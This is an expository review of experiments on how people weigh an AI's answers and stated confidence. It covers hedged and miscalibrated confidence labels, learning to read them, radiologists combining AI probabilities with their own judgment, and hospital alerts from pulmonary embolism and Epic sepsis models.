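Only Study 2 measured confidence. On a 100-point scale, access to the AI raised it from 30 to 76 when participants were not paid for accuracy, and from 38 to 74 when they were.

Participants paid for accuracy gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were at least 50% sure. Paying for accuracy made people consult the AI less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3) and get more answers right when they had access to it. It also made them somewhat more willing to decline in Studies 3 and 4, but they still answered far too often. In Study 3, those who were paid for accuracy and had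 access to the AI were right 16% of the time and wrong 76% of the time, losing an average of 6 cents per question. Those paid for accuracy without access to the AI lost about half a cent per question.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly delegating to the AI, because its advice was usually wrong. But someone who expects an AI to know about films has good reason to answer, and can't be blamed for not knowing that the questions were chosen to make the AI fail. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest question right. The experiments therefore show that people treat an unqualified answer as good enough to act on, but not how often this is a mistake in ordinary use. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

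The share of correct answers fell by nearly two-thirds or more when people weren't paid for accuracy. It would have stayed the same if the AI had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong guesses, so people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. A 10-cent incentive recovered some of these answers, although the advice was no better.

### The user's own confidence

People weigh a chatbot's apparent confidence against their own. In the visual puzzle experiment with 27 people, Cohen and colleagues asked participants how confident they were before showing them the AI's answer. For each additional point of confidence on the five-point scale, the odds that participants would adopt a conflicting answer from the AI fell by 42%.

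Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found the same tendency in a more open-ended task. They asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip and offered them a plan written by ChatGPT, which participants requested for 81% of the events. People who had less confidence in themselves, or more confidence in the AI, were more likely to request the plan, and their own plans resembled it more closely.

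This is sensible only if people can tell when they know something, and Steyvers and colleagues found little sign that they can. Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging whether the model's answers on that subject were right.

Relying on the AI also made people overlook what it had left out. Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed important steps from the AI's plans. In a second experiment, they randomly assigned 300 people to plan with or without the AI's advice. People with advice included 18% of the removed steps, compared with 25% for those without it. The advice still made plans more complete overall. They covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% without advice.

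The paper also concludes that receiving advice raised people's confidence in themselves, but the evidence for this is thin. On average, self-confidence after planning was no different with or without advice, though people's ratings before the task predicted their ratings afterwards less closely if they had received advice. The advice also didn't affect self-confidence when they later planned another event alone. The much larger jump in the film experiments was in confidence in "your answer", which had often come from the AI, rather than in people's confidence in their own ability.

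### When trust ratings and behavior disagree

People can rate one system lower than another and still rely on it more. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants rated the hesitant agent as less competent than the confident one (2.45 against 3.35 out of 5), and only 40% wanted to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident agent. But they relied more on the hesitant agent's moderate phrases. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges reduced people's stated willingness to use the system but not their ratings of its trustworthiness, which were close to 4 out of 5 in every group that saw the AI.

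People's accounts of their own behavior aren't reliable. Kim and colleagues asked participants what they had based each answer on. Depending on the group, participants reported reading the AI's linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, but clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source.

Agreement measures behavior, but it overstates reliance. The group with no AI gave the same answer as the AI 58% of the time, so much of the 81% agreement in the unhedged group would have happened anyway. Asking people to answer before they see the advice, as Bo and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but it also makes them think about the question first, which many chatbot users don't do.

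Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting but show less of what people do. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' next messages after 368,644 chatbot responses that made a checkable claim or recommendation. In 71% of cases, users carried on without questioning the response. Users tended to ask for evidence or disagree outright more often when the response expressed uncertainty, and the association was slightly stronger for requests for evidence. This doesn't show that the wording caused the checking, since chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, which users would be more likely to check anyway. The records also miss anything users did outside the chat. A user who looked up the answer elsewhere, found that it was wrong and moved on to another question would count as having accepted it.

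## When stated confidence misleads, and whether users learn to correct it

People rely more on an answer that sounds confident, even when researchers assign the wording at random. A user who knew that a real system's stated confidence was too high or too low could correct for the error. In several experiments, researchers distorted an AI's stated confidence to test how much harm this does and whether experience with the system reduces it.

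### Labels that matched the answers and labels that didn't

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone. They then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles (50%), compared with about 26% for people working alone in a pilot.

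On eight of the 20 puzzles, the AI's stated confidence matched its answer, meaning it was either right and highly confident or wrong and only slightly confident. On seven, it was either wrong and highly confident or right and only slightly confident, and on the other five it was moderately confident. Seeing the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points where the AI's confidence matched its answer and by 2 points where it didn't.

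The researchers also measured two kinds of mistake. For over-reliance (automation bias), they took cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and compared how often people switched to a wrong answer with how often they ended up right. For under-reliance, which the paper calls conservatism bias, they took cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and compared how often people stayed wrong with how often they took the correct answer. Both measures are ratios of odds, but you can read them roughly as the number of mistakes for each good choice.

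| | Label matched | Label didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 20 points | 2 points |
| Over-reliance | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Under-reliance | 0.54 | 6.29 |

When the AI was wrong but reported high confidence, people gave up a correct answer roughly 46 times for every 100 times they kept one. When the AI was right but reported low confidence, people stayed wrong about six times for each time they accepted the correct answer.

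The table mostly shows that people followed high confidence and ignored low confidence, because wrong answers were always labelled "slightly confident" when the label matched and "highly confident" when it didn't. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed a problem with the mismatched labels, but the reliance figures can be explained without that. Some of the difference between matching and mismatched labels may also come from the puzzles, because everybody saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels.

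### Why discrimination can matter more than calibration

The paper calls the matching labels "calibrated", but a calibrated AI should be right about three times in ten when it states 30% confidence, and this experiment would have counted those three correct answers as miscalibrated. If an AI's labels always matched, users would know exactly which answers to accept, but that requires perfect discrimination between right and wrong answers, which is a much stronger property than calibration.

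Suppose a person has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. AI A is right 70% of the time and states 70% for every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, and the person does best by always following it, which gets 70% right. AI B is right only 60% of the time, but half its answers have a 95% chance of being right and the other half have a 25% chance, and it states a different confidence for each half. A person who follows B on the first half and ignores it on the second gets 77.5% right. This works even if B states 70% for the first half and 50% for the second, as long as the person has learned how often B is right at each stated confidence.

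The colored-dot experiment described earlier, in which a less accurate AI helped people as much as a more accurate one, tested this idea. Li and Steyvers had worked out beforehand when such a reversal should occur. It requires a person who can do better than guessing, because someone who is only guessing should follow the AI every time, and then only the AI's accuracy matters.

### A 10-point error that few people notice

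Real miscalibration is often milder than a confident label on a wrong answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a mild form in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants judged which of three American cities a photo showed, and on their own they were right 65% of the time. A simulated AI was right 70% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

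In the first experiment, 126 people practiced on ten photos without learning the answers. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognized that it was miscalibrated. Most thought its confidence was about right. In the second experiment, another 126 people were told whether the AI was underconfident, overconfident or well calibrated. They also saw the correct answer after each practice photo and a summary of the AI's accuracy. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognized the miscalibration. Everyone then judged 30 more photos without feedback.

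| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted, no help | Advice adopted, with help | Accuracy gain, no help | Accuracy gain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Knowing about the miscalibration did not significantly improve anyone's results. With the overconfident AI, people accepted less bad advice but also rejected more good advice. They lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence, when they could have subtracted ten points from each stated confidence level. The answers were as accurate as those of the calibrated AI.

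The explanation they received may have encouraged this, because its example of an overconfident AI claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Ten practice photos could not have corrected the impression. If an AI is right 70% of the time overall, its accuracy on ten photos will typically differ from that by about 14 points through luck alone. A user would need results from more than 80 answers before a 10-point gap was twice the typical error. Many people never check that many answers from one system on one kind of question.

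### Learning to read four patterns of confidence

Larger distortions are easier to learn. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right. Each time, participants watched a one-second animation of colored dots and saw the AI's answer to which color was most common, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. They learned immediately whether their judgment was right and earned a cent if it was. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

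The AI was right half the time. The four groups differed in how the AI's confidence related to its correctness. The table gives the AI's median confidence when it was right and when it was wrong, and participants' accuracy in the first and last ten trials.

| Pattern | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Early accuracy | Late accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
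| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19%, about the same as people with the standard AI. Unlike overconfidence and underconfidence, the reversed pattern remained an obstacle. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in that group still got no more than 60% right, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

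These results are encouraging, but the task was much easier than learning about a real AI. The two distributions of confidence barely overlapped, so a participant who knew the best cutoff could have been right 97% of the time. Even the standard pattern was far from calibrated. The researchers' distributions imply that an answer with a stated confidence of 60% was right about 96% of the time, and one at 40% about 4% of the time. The AUROC was above 0.99, compared with 0.53 to 0.59 for the stated confidence of the four language models that Kumaran tested on factual questions. Users could not learn to pick out the right answers from a signal that weak, however much they practiced.

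Participants also made no decision of their own. They had no independent answer to weigh against the AI's, and both kinds of mistake counted equally, so they only had to know whether the AI was more likely right than wrong. A doctor who acts when a risk exceeds 10% has to tell a 5% chance from a 20% chance, and the experiment didn't test whether people can learn to do that.

### A model of how people read a stated confidence

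Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model based on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability c are

logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance of being right that the person believes it has, then

logit(v) = b + w × logit(c)

The number b is the person's baseline trust, and a higher b makes every answer seem more credible. The number w is the person's sensitivity to the stated confidence. Somebody with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the confidence at face value, somebody with w = 0 ignores it, and somebody with a negative w treats high confidence as a bad sign.

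At the start of the experiment, the fitted averages were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. With these values, people read a stated 10% as about 29%, 50% as about 65%, and 90% as about 89%. They took high confidence almost literally but trusted the AI too much when its stated confidence was low. The parameters varied from person to person, especially w, which had a standard deviation of 1.8.

After each trial, the person compares the belief with the result. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The two numbers then change as follows:

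error = g − v

new b = b + (learning rate for b) × error

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × error × logit(c)

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain conditioning in animals. The learning rates vary between people and depend on whether the AI was right or wrong.

Suppose the AI states 90% and is wrong. The person had read that as 89%, so the error is −0.89. In the overconfident group, the average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for baseline trust (b) and 0.05 for sensitivity (w). At these rates, b falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and w falls from 0.69 to 0.59, so the person reads the next stated 90% as about 82%. After 50 trials, average b in this group had fallen to −1.9, at which a person reads a stated 50% as about 13%. In the underconfident group, b rose to 2.5.

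In the model, people who learned the reversed pattern ended with an average w of −2.15, which means they interpreted the AI's confidence in reverse. Those who failed to learn it ended at almost exactly zero. They had stopped believing the AI's confidence but hadn't discovered that they could use it by reversing it.

The model predicted 75% of individual judgments, so it is a fair summary of this task. But it has only two adjustable parameters, and they apply to every question. If a chatbot were overconfident about chemistry and underconfident about history, the model would need separate values for each subject, and users would have to learn both.

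### When the right answer arrives late or never

Both dot experiments gave immediate feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this feedback matters, using real conversations with GPT-4.5. In their largest experiment on this question, 420 students first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability. Some then discussed five of their answers with the AI, which the researchers had told which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for a wrong one with others. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer in which the student had been very confident (95% on average). The table shows how often it succeeded.

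| AI's record on the first four questions | Students who saw the correct answers | Students who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. The result was even clearer in an earlier experiment with questions on which students had been unsure, where the always-wrong AI persuaded 89% without feedback and the always-right one 90%. Those students did rate the always-right AI as making fewer errors, but they didn't act on this.

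Feedback can also lead people to trust an advisor too much. Students who had seen the AI prove right four times were easy to talk out of an answer they knew on the fifth question. A good record is normally a sensible reason for trust, but the researchers had arranged for the AI to be wrong that time. The conversations tested whether people learn how reliable an advisor is, not whether they learn what each level of its numerical confidence means, which should be harder.

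Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory is often poor. The results of financial or dietary advice can take years to appear, a job application may fail for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's suggestions, and many personal or political questions never get a clear answer. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 participants command a simulated naval battle with one AI advisor for attack and another for defense. Participants saw their final score only at the end of each game. After a bad result, they often changed the timing of their attacks, although the timing of their defense mattered more. The study is small, but it shows that people can respond strongly to delayed feedback and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

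### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

If people misread honest probabilities, a developer might distort the numbers to improve people's decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing people's income from census data. Participants marked their answer on a sliding scale between two options, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their mark. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers.

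The researchers first observed that people changed their response only about half the time. They fitted a model of when people respond to advice and by how much, and used it to find the distortion that should produce the best final answers. If A is the log-odds of the original advice, the distorted log-odds have the same sign and the size

α × |A| + β

The distortion never changes which option the advice favors. The parameter β sets the minimum confidence displayed for the favored option, which is 73% at β = 1. The best distortion had a large β, which made low-confidence advice look much more confident.

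In the main experiment, with 50 Americans per task, the exaggerated advice raised accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among new participants in Britain, who did only the two picture tasks, final accuracy with the exaggerated advice was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The combined improvement was statistically significant.

This seems to contradict the city-photo experiment by Li and colleagues, where overconfidence made results worse. The difference is probably due to the quality of the advice. On the paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone 64% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. In the city-photo experiment, the AI was right 70% of the time and people 65%, which left little to gain from extra deference. The American results fit this explanation, because the gains were larger on the two tasks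 with more accurate advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues also report telling participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, so on the paintings the exaggeration may partly have made up for an understatement, and stating the true accuracy might have produced some of the same gain.

The exaggerated numbers are false, and Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use. The method also takes a decision away from the user, because the researchers chose the distortion to make answers as accurate as possible, treating false positives and false negatives alike. With α and β both set to 1, for example, a 20% chance of cancer would appear as about 8%. A surgeon who would choose the larger operation for any chance above 10% would then choose the smaller one.

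The benefit may not last either. The participants got no feedback on individual questions, and the study didn't track how they adapted. People in the dot experiment learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials when they could see the results. If users of exaggerated advice did the same, the developer would have to exaggerate further to keep the benefit, and users who learned of the practice might also stop trusting the answers themselves. Companies also have reasons unrelated to accuracy for wanting people to follow their products' advice.

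A milder proposal is to adjust the displayed probabilities for known quirks in how people perceive them. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher, so if 90% feels like 80%, the system should display 90% when its estimate is 80%. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* with 150 people deciding whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of rain and 175 deciding whether to approve loans. Calibrating the model made little difference to how closely people's actions tracked its predictions, but adding the correction made them track significantly more closely, with no change in reported trust.

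That result measures how far people followed the numbers, and the study doesn't report whether their decisions got better. Somebody who cancels a picnic at a 30% chance of rain may do so because they dislike getting wet rather than because they misperceive 30%, but the correction would change the number either way.

### Understating confidence to teach users

An AI's distorted confidence can also affect people's judgments after they stop using it. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved toward the AI's stated confidence, and that the shift could persist after the AI was no longer involved. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct weakened the effect.

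*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which this tendency did some good. Three hundred novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. They trained with the correct answers, practiced with predictions from an image classifier that was right 94% of the time, and then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate model. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only yes-or-no predictions.

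Only the first group became better calibrated. Their calibration error, measured as a component of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups hardly changed. The novices gave far too many extreme estimates at first, since they were right only about 70% of the time. The classifier was accurate enough to justify near-certain estimates, but novices who copied them would be overconfident. The first group learned from the cautious numbers to give less extreme estimates, but didn't clearly become better than the other groups at telling the two kinds of cell apart.

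The improvement was in estimates that people made without the AI. The same cautious display would be a poor choice for an actual diagnosis, because it would understate the reliability of a very accurate classifier.

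## Combining an AI's probability with one's own judgment: evidence from medicine

Participants in the colored-dot experiments had no information that the AI lacked, but doctors often do. A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pneumonia is a likely cause, and if not, cancer becomes more likely. A program that reads only the image can't take the cough into account. A doctor who combines the program's probability with the patient's history should therefore do better than the program alone or a doctor without it.

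### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether this happens with 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. The radiologists read X-rays of past Stanford patients, used a slider to give the probability that each of several conditions was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad conditions: cloudy patches in the lungs (airspace opacity), and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it.

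Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and some with both. Sixty-eight of them read the same patients' X-rays with and without the AI's probabilities.

About 60% of the participants had used AI tools for radiology before. The researchers told them how the AI had performed compared with other radiologists, explained that it used only the X-ray, and showed them its output for fifty example patients. Participants had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before they could start.

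### How the researchers decided who was right

Many chest conditions have no definitive test. Where one exists, doctors usually order it only for patients they already suspect of having the condition, so test results would cover an unrepresentative group. The researchers instead asked five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital, each with at least ten years' experience, to estimate the probability of each condition in all 324 patients from the X-ray and the history. The researchers counted a condition as present if the average of the five estimates was above 50%.

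"Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with a panel of experts. If all five experts missed the same faint tumor, a participant or AI that spotted it would score lower. Agreement with the panel also doesn't measure whether a diagnosis led to better treatment. But agreeing with five specialists is probably good for patients on average. The results also held when the researchers lowered the cut-off to 30%, built the standard from other participants' readings, or kept only the cases on which the panel was clearly on one side of 50%.

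### When the AI's probabilities helped and when they harmed

The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its probability with a radiologist's own reached 0.88, so using both could improve predictions.

When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the panel's verdict. When they saw the clinical history, their estimates moved 4% closer to the panel's verdict. The radiologists were therefore able to benefit from extra information, and they weren't ignoring the AI.

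The average effect was roughly zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Seeing the AI's probability improved radiologists' estimates when it was below 20% and made them worse when it was between about 20% and 60%. Very high probabilities were too rare to say much about, so the evidence that confident predictions help is mostly about predictions that a condition is absent. The AI's probabilities also improved the estimates of radiologists who had been unsure, and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a condition was absent.

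Extra information should never harm an ideal decision maker on average, because they can ignore it if they can't use it. The losses must therefore come from how the radiologists combined the AI's probability with their own judgment.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose one in five patients with certain symptoms has pneumonia, so the odds before anyone looks at the X-ray are 1:4. The doctor sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4:4, or a probability of 50%.

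The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 50%. Taken alone, its report is also 4:1 evidence, because it moves the odds from 1:4 to even. If the doctor and the AI both relied only on the shadow, the report adds no information and the correct probability is still 50%. A doctor who treats the report as independent evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16:4, or 80%.

If the AI's evidence had been independent, for example from a blood test that the doctor hadn't seen, 80% would have been correct. The AI's number is the same in both cases, so the doctor can't tell from it how much of the AI's evidence they have already used. Real cases usually fall in between, since an image classifier may detect some patterns that a person overlooks.

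Double counting can even push a doctor in the wrong direction. Suppose that the probability for a typical patient is again 20%, the doctor studies the X-ray and arrives at 70%, and the AI reports 30%. On its own, the AI's figure is mild evidence of pneumonia because it is above 20%, and a doctor who counted it as separate evidence would go above 70%. But the AI used the same image and arrived at a much lower probability, which may be a good reason for the doctor to go below 70%. Middling probabilities are therefore risky when a condition is rare, because they look like weak evidence for the condition when a doctor who has already seen the image may need to treat them as evidence against it.

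### The weights that radiologists gave to each source

Agarwal and colleagues describe the updating with a model that works in log-odds, like the model of learning described earlier:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

"Own odds" are the radiologist's odds without the AI, and they already include the starting odds. The strength of the evidence is a ratio, such as the 4 in the example. Someone who updates perfectly has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to their own. The researchers call a b smaller than d automation neglect, and a b larger than d automation bias.

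To estimate the weights, the researchers had to measure how much the AI's probability added to what a radiologist had already learned from the image. They trained a separate machine-learning model to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's unaided ones. They then compared versions of the updating model in which radiologists did or didn't allow for the overlap between the AI's information and their own. The version in which radiologists ignored the overlap fit much better than the others, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88.

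The typical radiologist thus made two errors that partly offset each other, giving the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and treating it as independent of their own. In the pneumonia example, a doctor using these weights would move from 50% to 59%. That is 9 points too high if the evidence is fully shared and 21 points too low if it is fully independent.

Only the second error can explain the harm, because a person who merely gives the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, which is better than not moving. The table groups the readings by how the AI's evidence compared with its face value, which is its strength for someone with no evidence of their own. The last two columns show how the AI's probabilities changed the average distance from the panel's verdict, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements.

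| AI's evidence after allowing for overlap | Share of readings | Radiologists | Ideal updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as strong as face value | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Same direction but weaker | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The weights are averages, and individual radiologists varied. About 48% did better with the AI. An earlier analysis that the paper cites found that neither experience nor skill without the AI reliably predicted which ones would. Paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

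### Responding to a recommendation without a number

A log-odds model predicts that evidence of a given strength changes an unsure person's probability much more than a confident person's. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4:1 raises a probability of 50% to 80%, but raises one of 5% to only 17%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) found the reverse when the AI gave a verdict instead of a probability. The 377 US participants looked at 160 photos of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates.

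Participants changed their estimates most when they had been nearly certain and the AI contradicted them. They changed them less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when they had been nearly certain and the AI agreed. The pattern was the same whether or not they had learned how accurate the AI was and how it had been developed.

The kind of model that Agarwal and colleagues used for radiologists fit these 60,252 pairs of estimates less well than two alternatives. In the simpler alternative, people take "More likely Over 21" to mean that the probability is at least 50%, and move part of the way there. Somebody at 5% then moves a long way, somebody at 45% moves a little, and somebody at 70% stays put because the recommendation contains nothing new. (In the data, people stopped moving at about 62% rather than 50%.)

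This doesn't refute the radiology results. The radiologists saw probabilities, and a more flexible model of their decisions gave nearly the same answers as the simple one. Judging ages from photographs is also very different from reading X-rays. But many medical systems give only a yes or no, and for those the experiment with faces may be the better guide. It suggests that a warning without a probability would change a doctor's judgment most when the doctor was surest that nothing was wrong, whether or not so large a change was justified.

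### AI flags for pulmonary embolism in practice

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied an AI that checks scans for pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the arteries of the lungs) as it spread through a US hospital system between 2019 and 2022. Their data cover 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans, including some from before the AI was introduced. The AI doesn't report a probability. It shows the radiologist an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area if it detects a clot, and a grey marker if it doesn't.

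Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but the rarity of clots is a simpler explanation. The AI flagged only about 11% of scans, so the same number of disagreements is a much larger share of its positive results than of its negative ones. The AI alone reported a clot in 1.7% of all scans and the radiologist alone in 1.6%, so the two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common.

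Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year but only about 12% by the second. They may have learned from later results that the AI was usually right, or they may have checked less carefully. The researchers leave both possibilities open and add that fear of liability may discourage doctors from overruling a flag. The vendor also improved the interface during these years.

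Repeat scans provide limited evidence on whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Among patients whose radiologist had rejected the AI's flag and who had another scan within 30 days, 65% were clear on the second scan according to both the radiologist and the AI, and 31% had a clot according to both. The percentages imply only about 26 such patients. Doctors also don't choose patients for a second scan at random, and a clot can form or dissolve within a month.

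We can't tell from the hospital data whether these radiologists gave the AI too little weight, as those in the experiment did, because nobody recorded what they would have concluded without it. In nearly all cases the alert arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, and the typical radiologist hovered over the AI's picture for about a third of alerts, so a radiologist who agreed with a flag may have already made the diagnosis. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in about 10% of scans both before and after the AI arrived. The study does show that radiologists' responses to the same kind of output can change greatly within two years, which an experiment lasting a few sessions can't show.

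### How a hospital turns a score into an alert

The embolism detector's vendor determines what counts as positive, but in other systems the hospital does. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. The model gives every patient a score and recalculates it every 15 minutes. An alert appears when the score passes a cut-off.

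In 2021, an evaluation by Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan made Epic's sepsis model notorious. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, well below Epic's own figure. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that, at a cut-off of 6, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalized patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports Epic's reply that Michigan had set a low cut-off, which was bound to produce more false alarms. However, 6 was within the range that Epic recommended.

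Epic and the Michigan team also disagreed about what the model was supposed to predict. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Later results have been closer to Michigan's figure than to Epic's. TechTarget describes a review of independent evaluations in which the model's average AUROC was 0.65.

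Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than a hundred health care organizations still used the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, and it performed better than the first in all four. To compare the health systems fairly, they found the cut-off at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each.

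| Health system | Cut-off | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

The score isn't a probability, although it runs from 0 to 100 like a percentage. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that Epic recommended a cut-off of 25 for initial evaluation, and that each health system then chooses its own after testing the model locally. A score of 20 would be well above Michigan's 60% cut-off but well below Emory's.

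At the cut-offs in the table, Michigan would have about seven falsely flagged patients for every correctly flagged one, and Oregon about three. A needless check may take a nurse a few minutes, while a missed case can be fatal, so even Michigan's ratio may be acceptable. But the health system has made this trade-off in advance for every patient, and the clinician gets the result as an alert.

### What clinicians do with the alerts

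In a hospital, one false alarm can affect the next decision, because people who get too many alerts stop paying attention. The simple threshold rule doesn't account for this. Tuttle and colleagues show how much the ratio of false to true alerts depends on the counting method. In three Boston-area hospitals, with a cut-off of 25, counting each patient once gave six false alerts for every true one. Counting every prediction separately, which is closer to what a doctor on a ward experiences, gave 24.

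Many hospitals therefore mute a patient's alerts for some hours after one goes off. Wong and colleagues recommend this but note that it can't make the alerts more accurate. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, muting for eight hours made them less accurate, lowering the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. An early false alarm could silence a later alert that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues tested a version of the model that hadn't been adjusted locally, so hospitals that have adjusted theirs may lose less accuracy.

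One response to an alert is a "sepsis huddle", a short meeting about the patient. In the emergency departments described in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), a pop-up interrupted the nurse and led clinicians to call one. Huddles and bedside checks let people use information the model doesn't have, and Wong and colleagues suggest both as ways to sort true alerts from false ones.

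Clinicians have often already noticed the sepsis by the time the alert appears. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied the first version in two county emergency departments in Texas, where the alert popped up when a doctor or nurse opened the patient's chart. Of 5,433 visits with sepsis, 3,180 produced no alert. In half of the remaining 2,253, the alert came after the sepsis had begun. The second version seems to do better. In the cases it caught, its score typically passed the cut-off 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before a clinician first ordered a relevant test or treatment. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the earlier warning reduced deaths.

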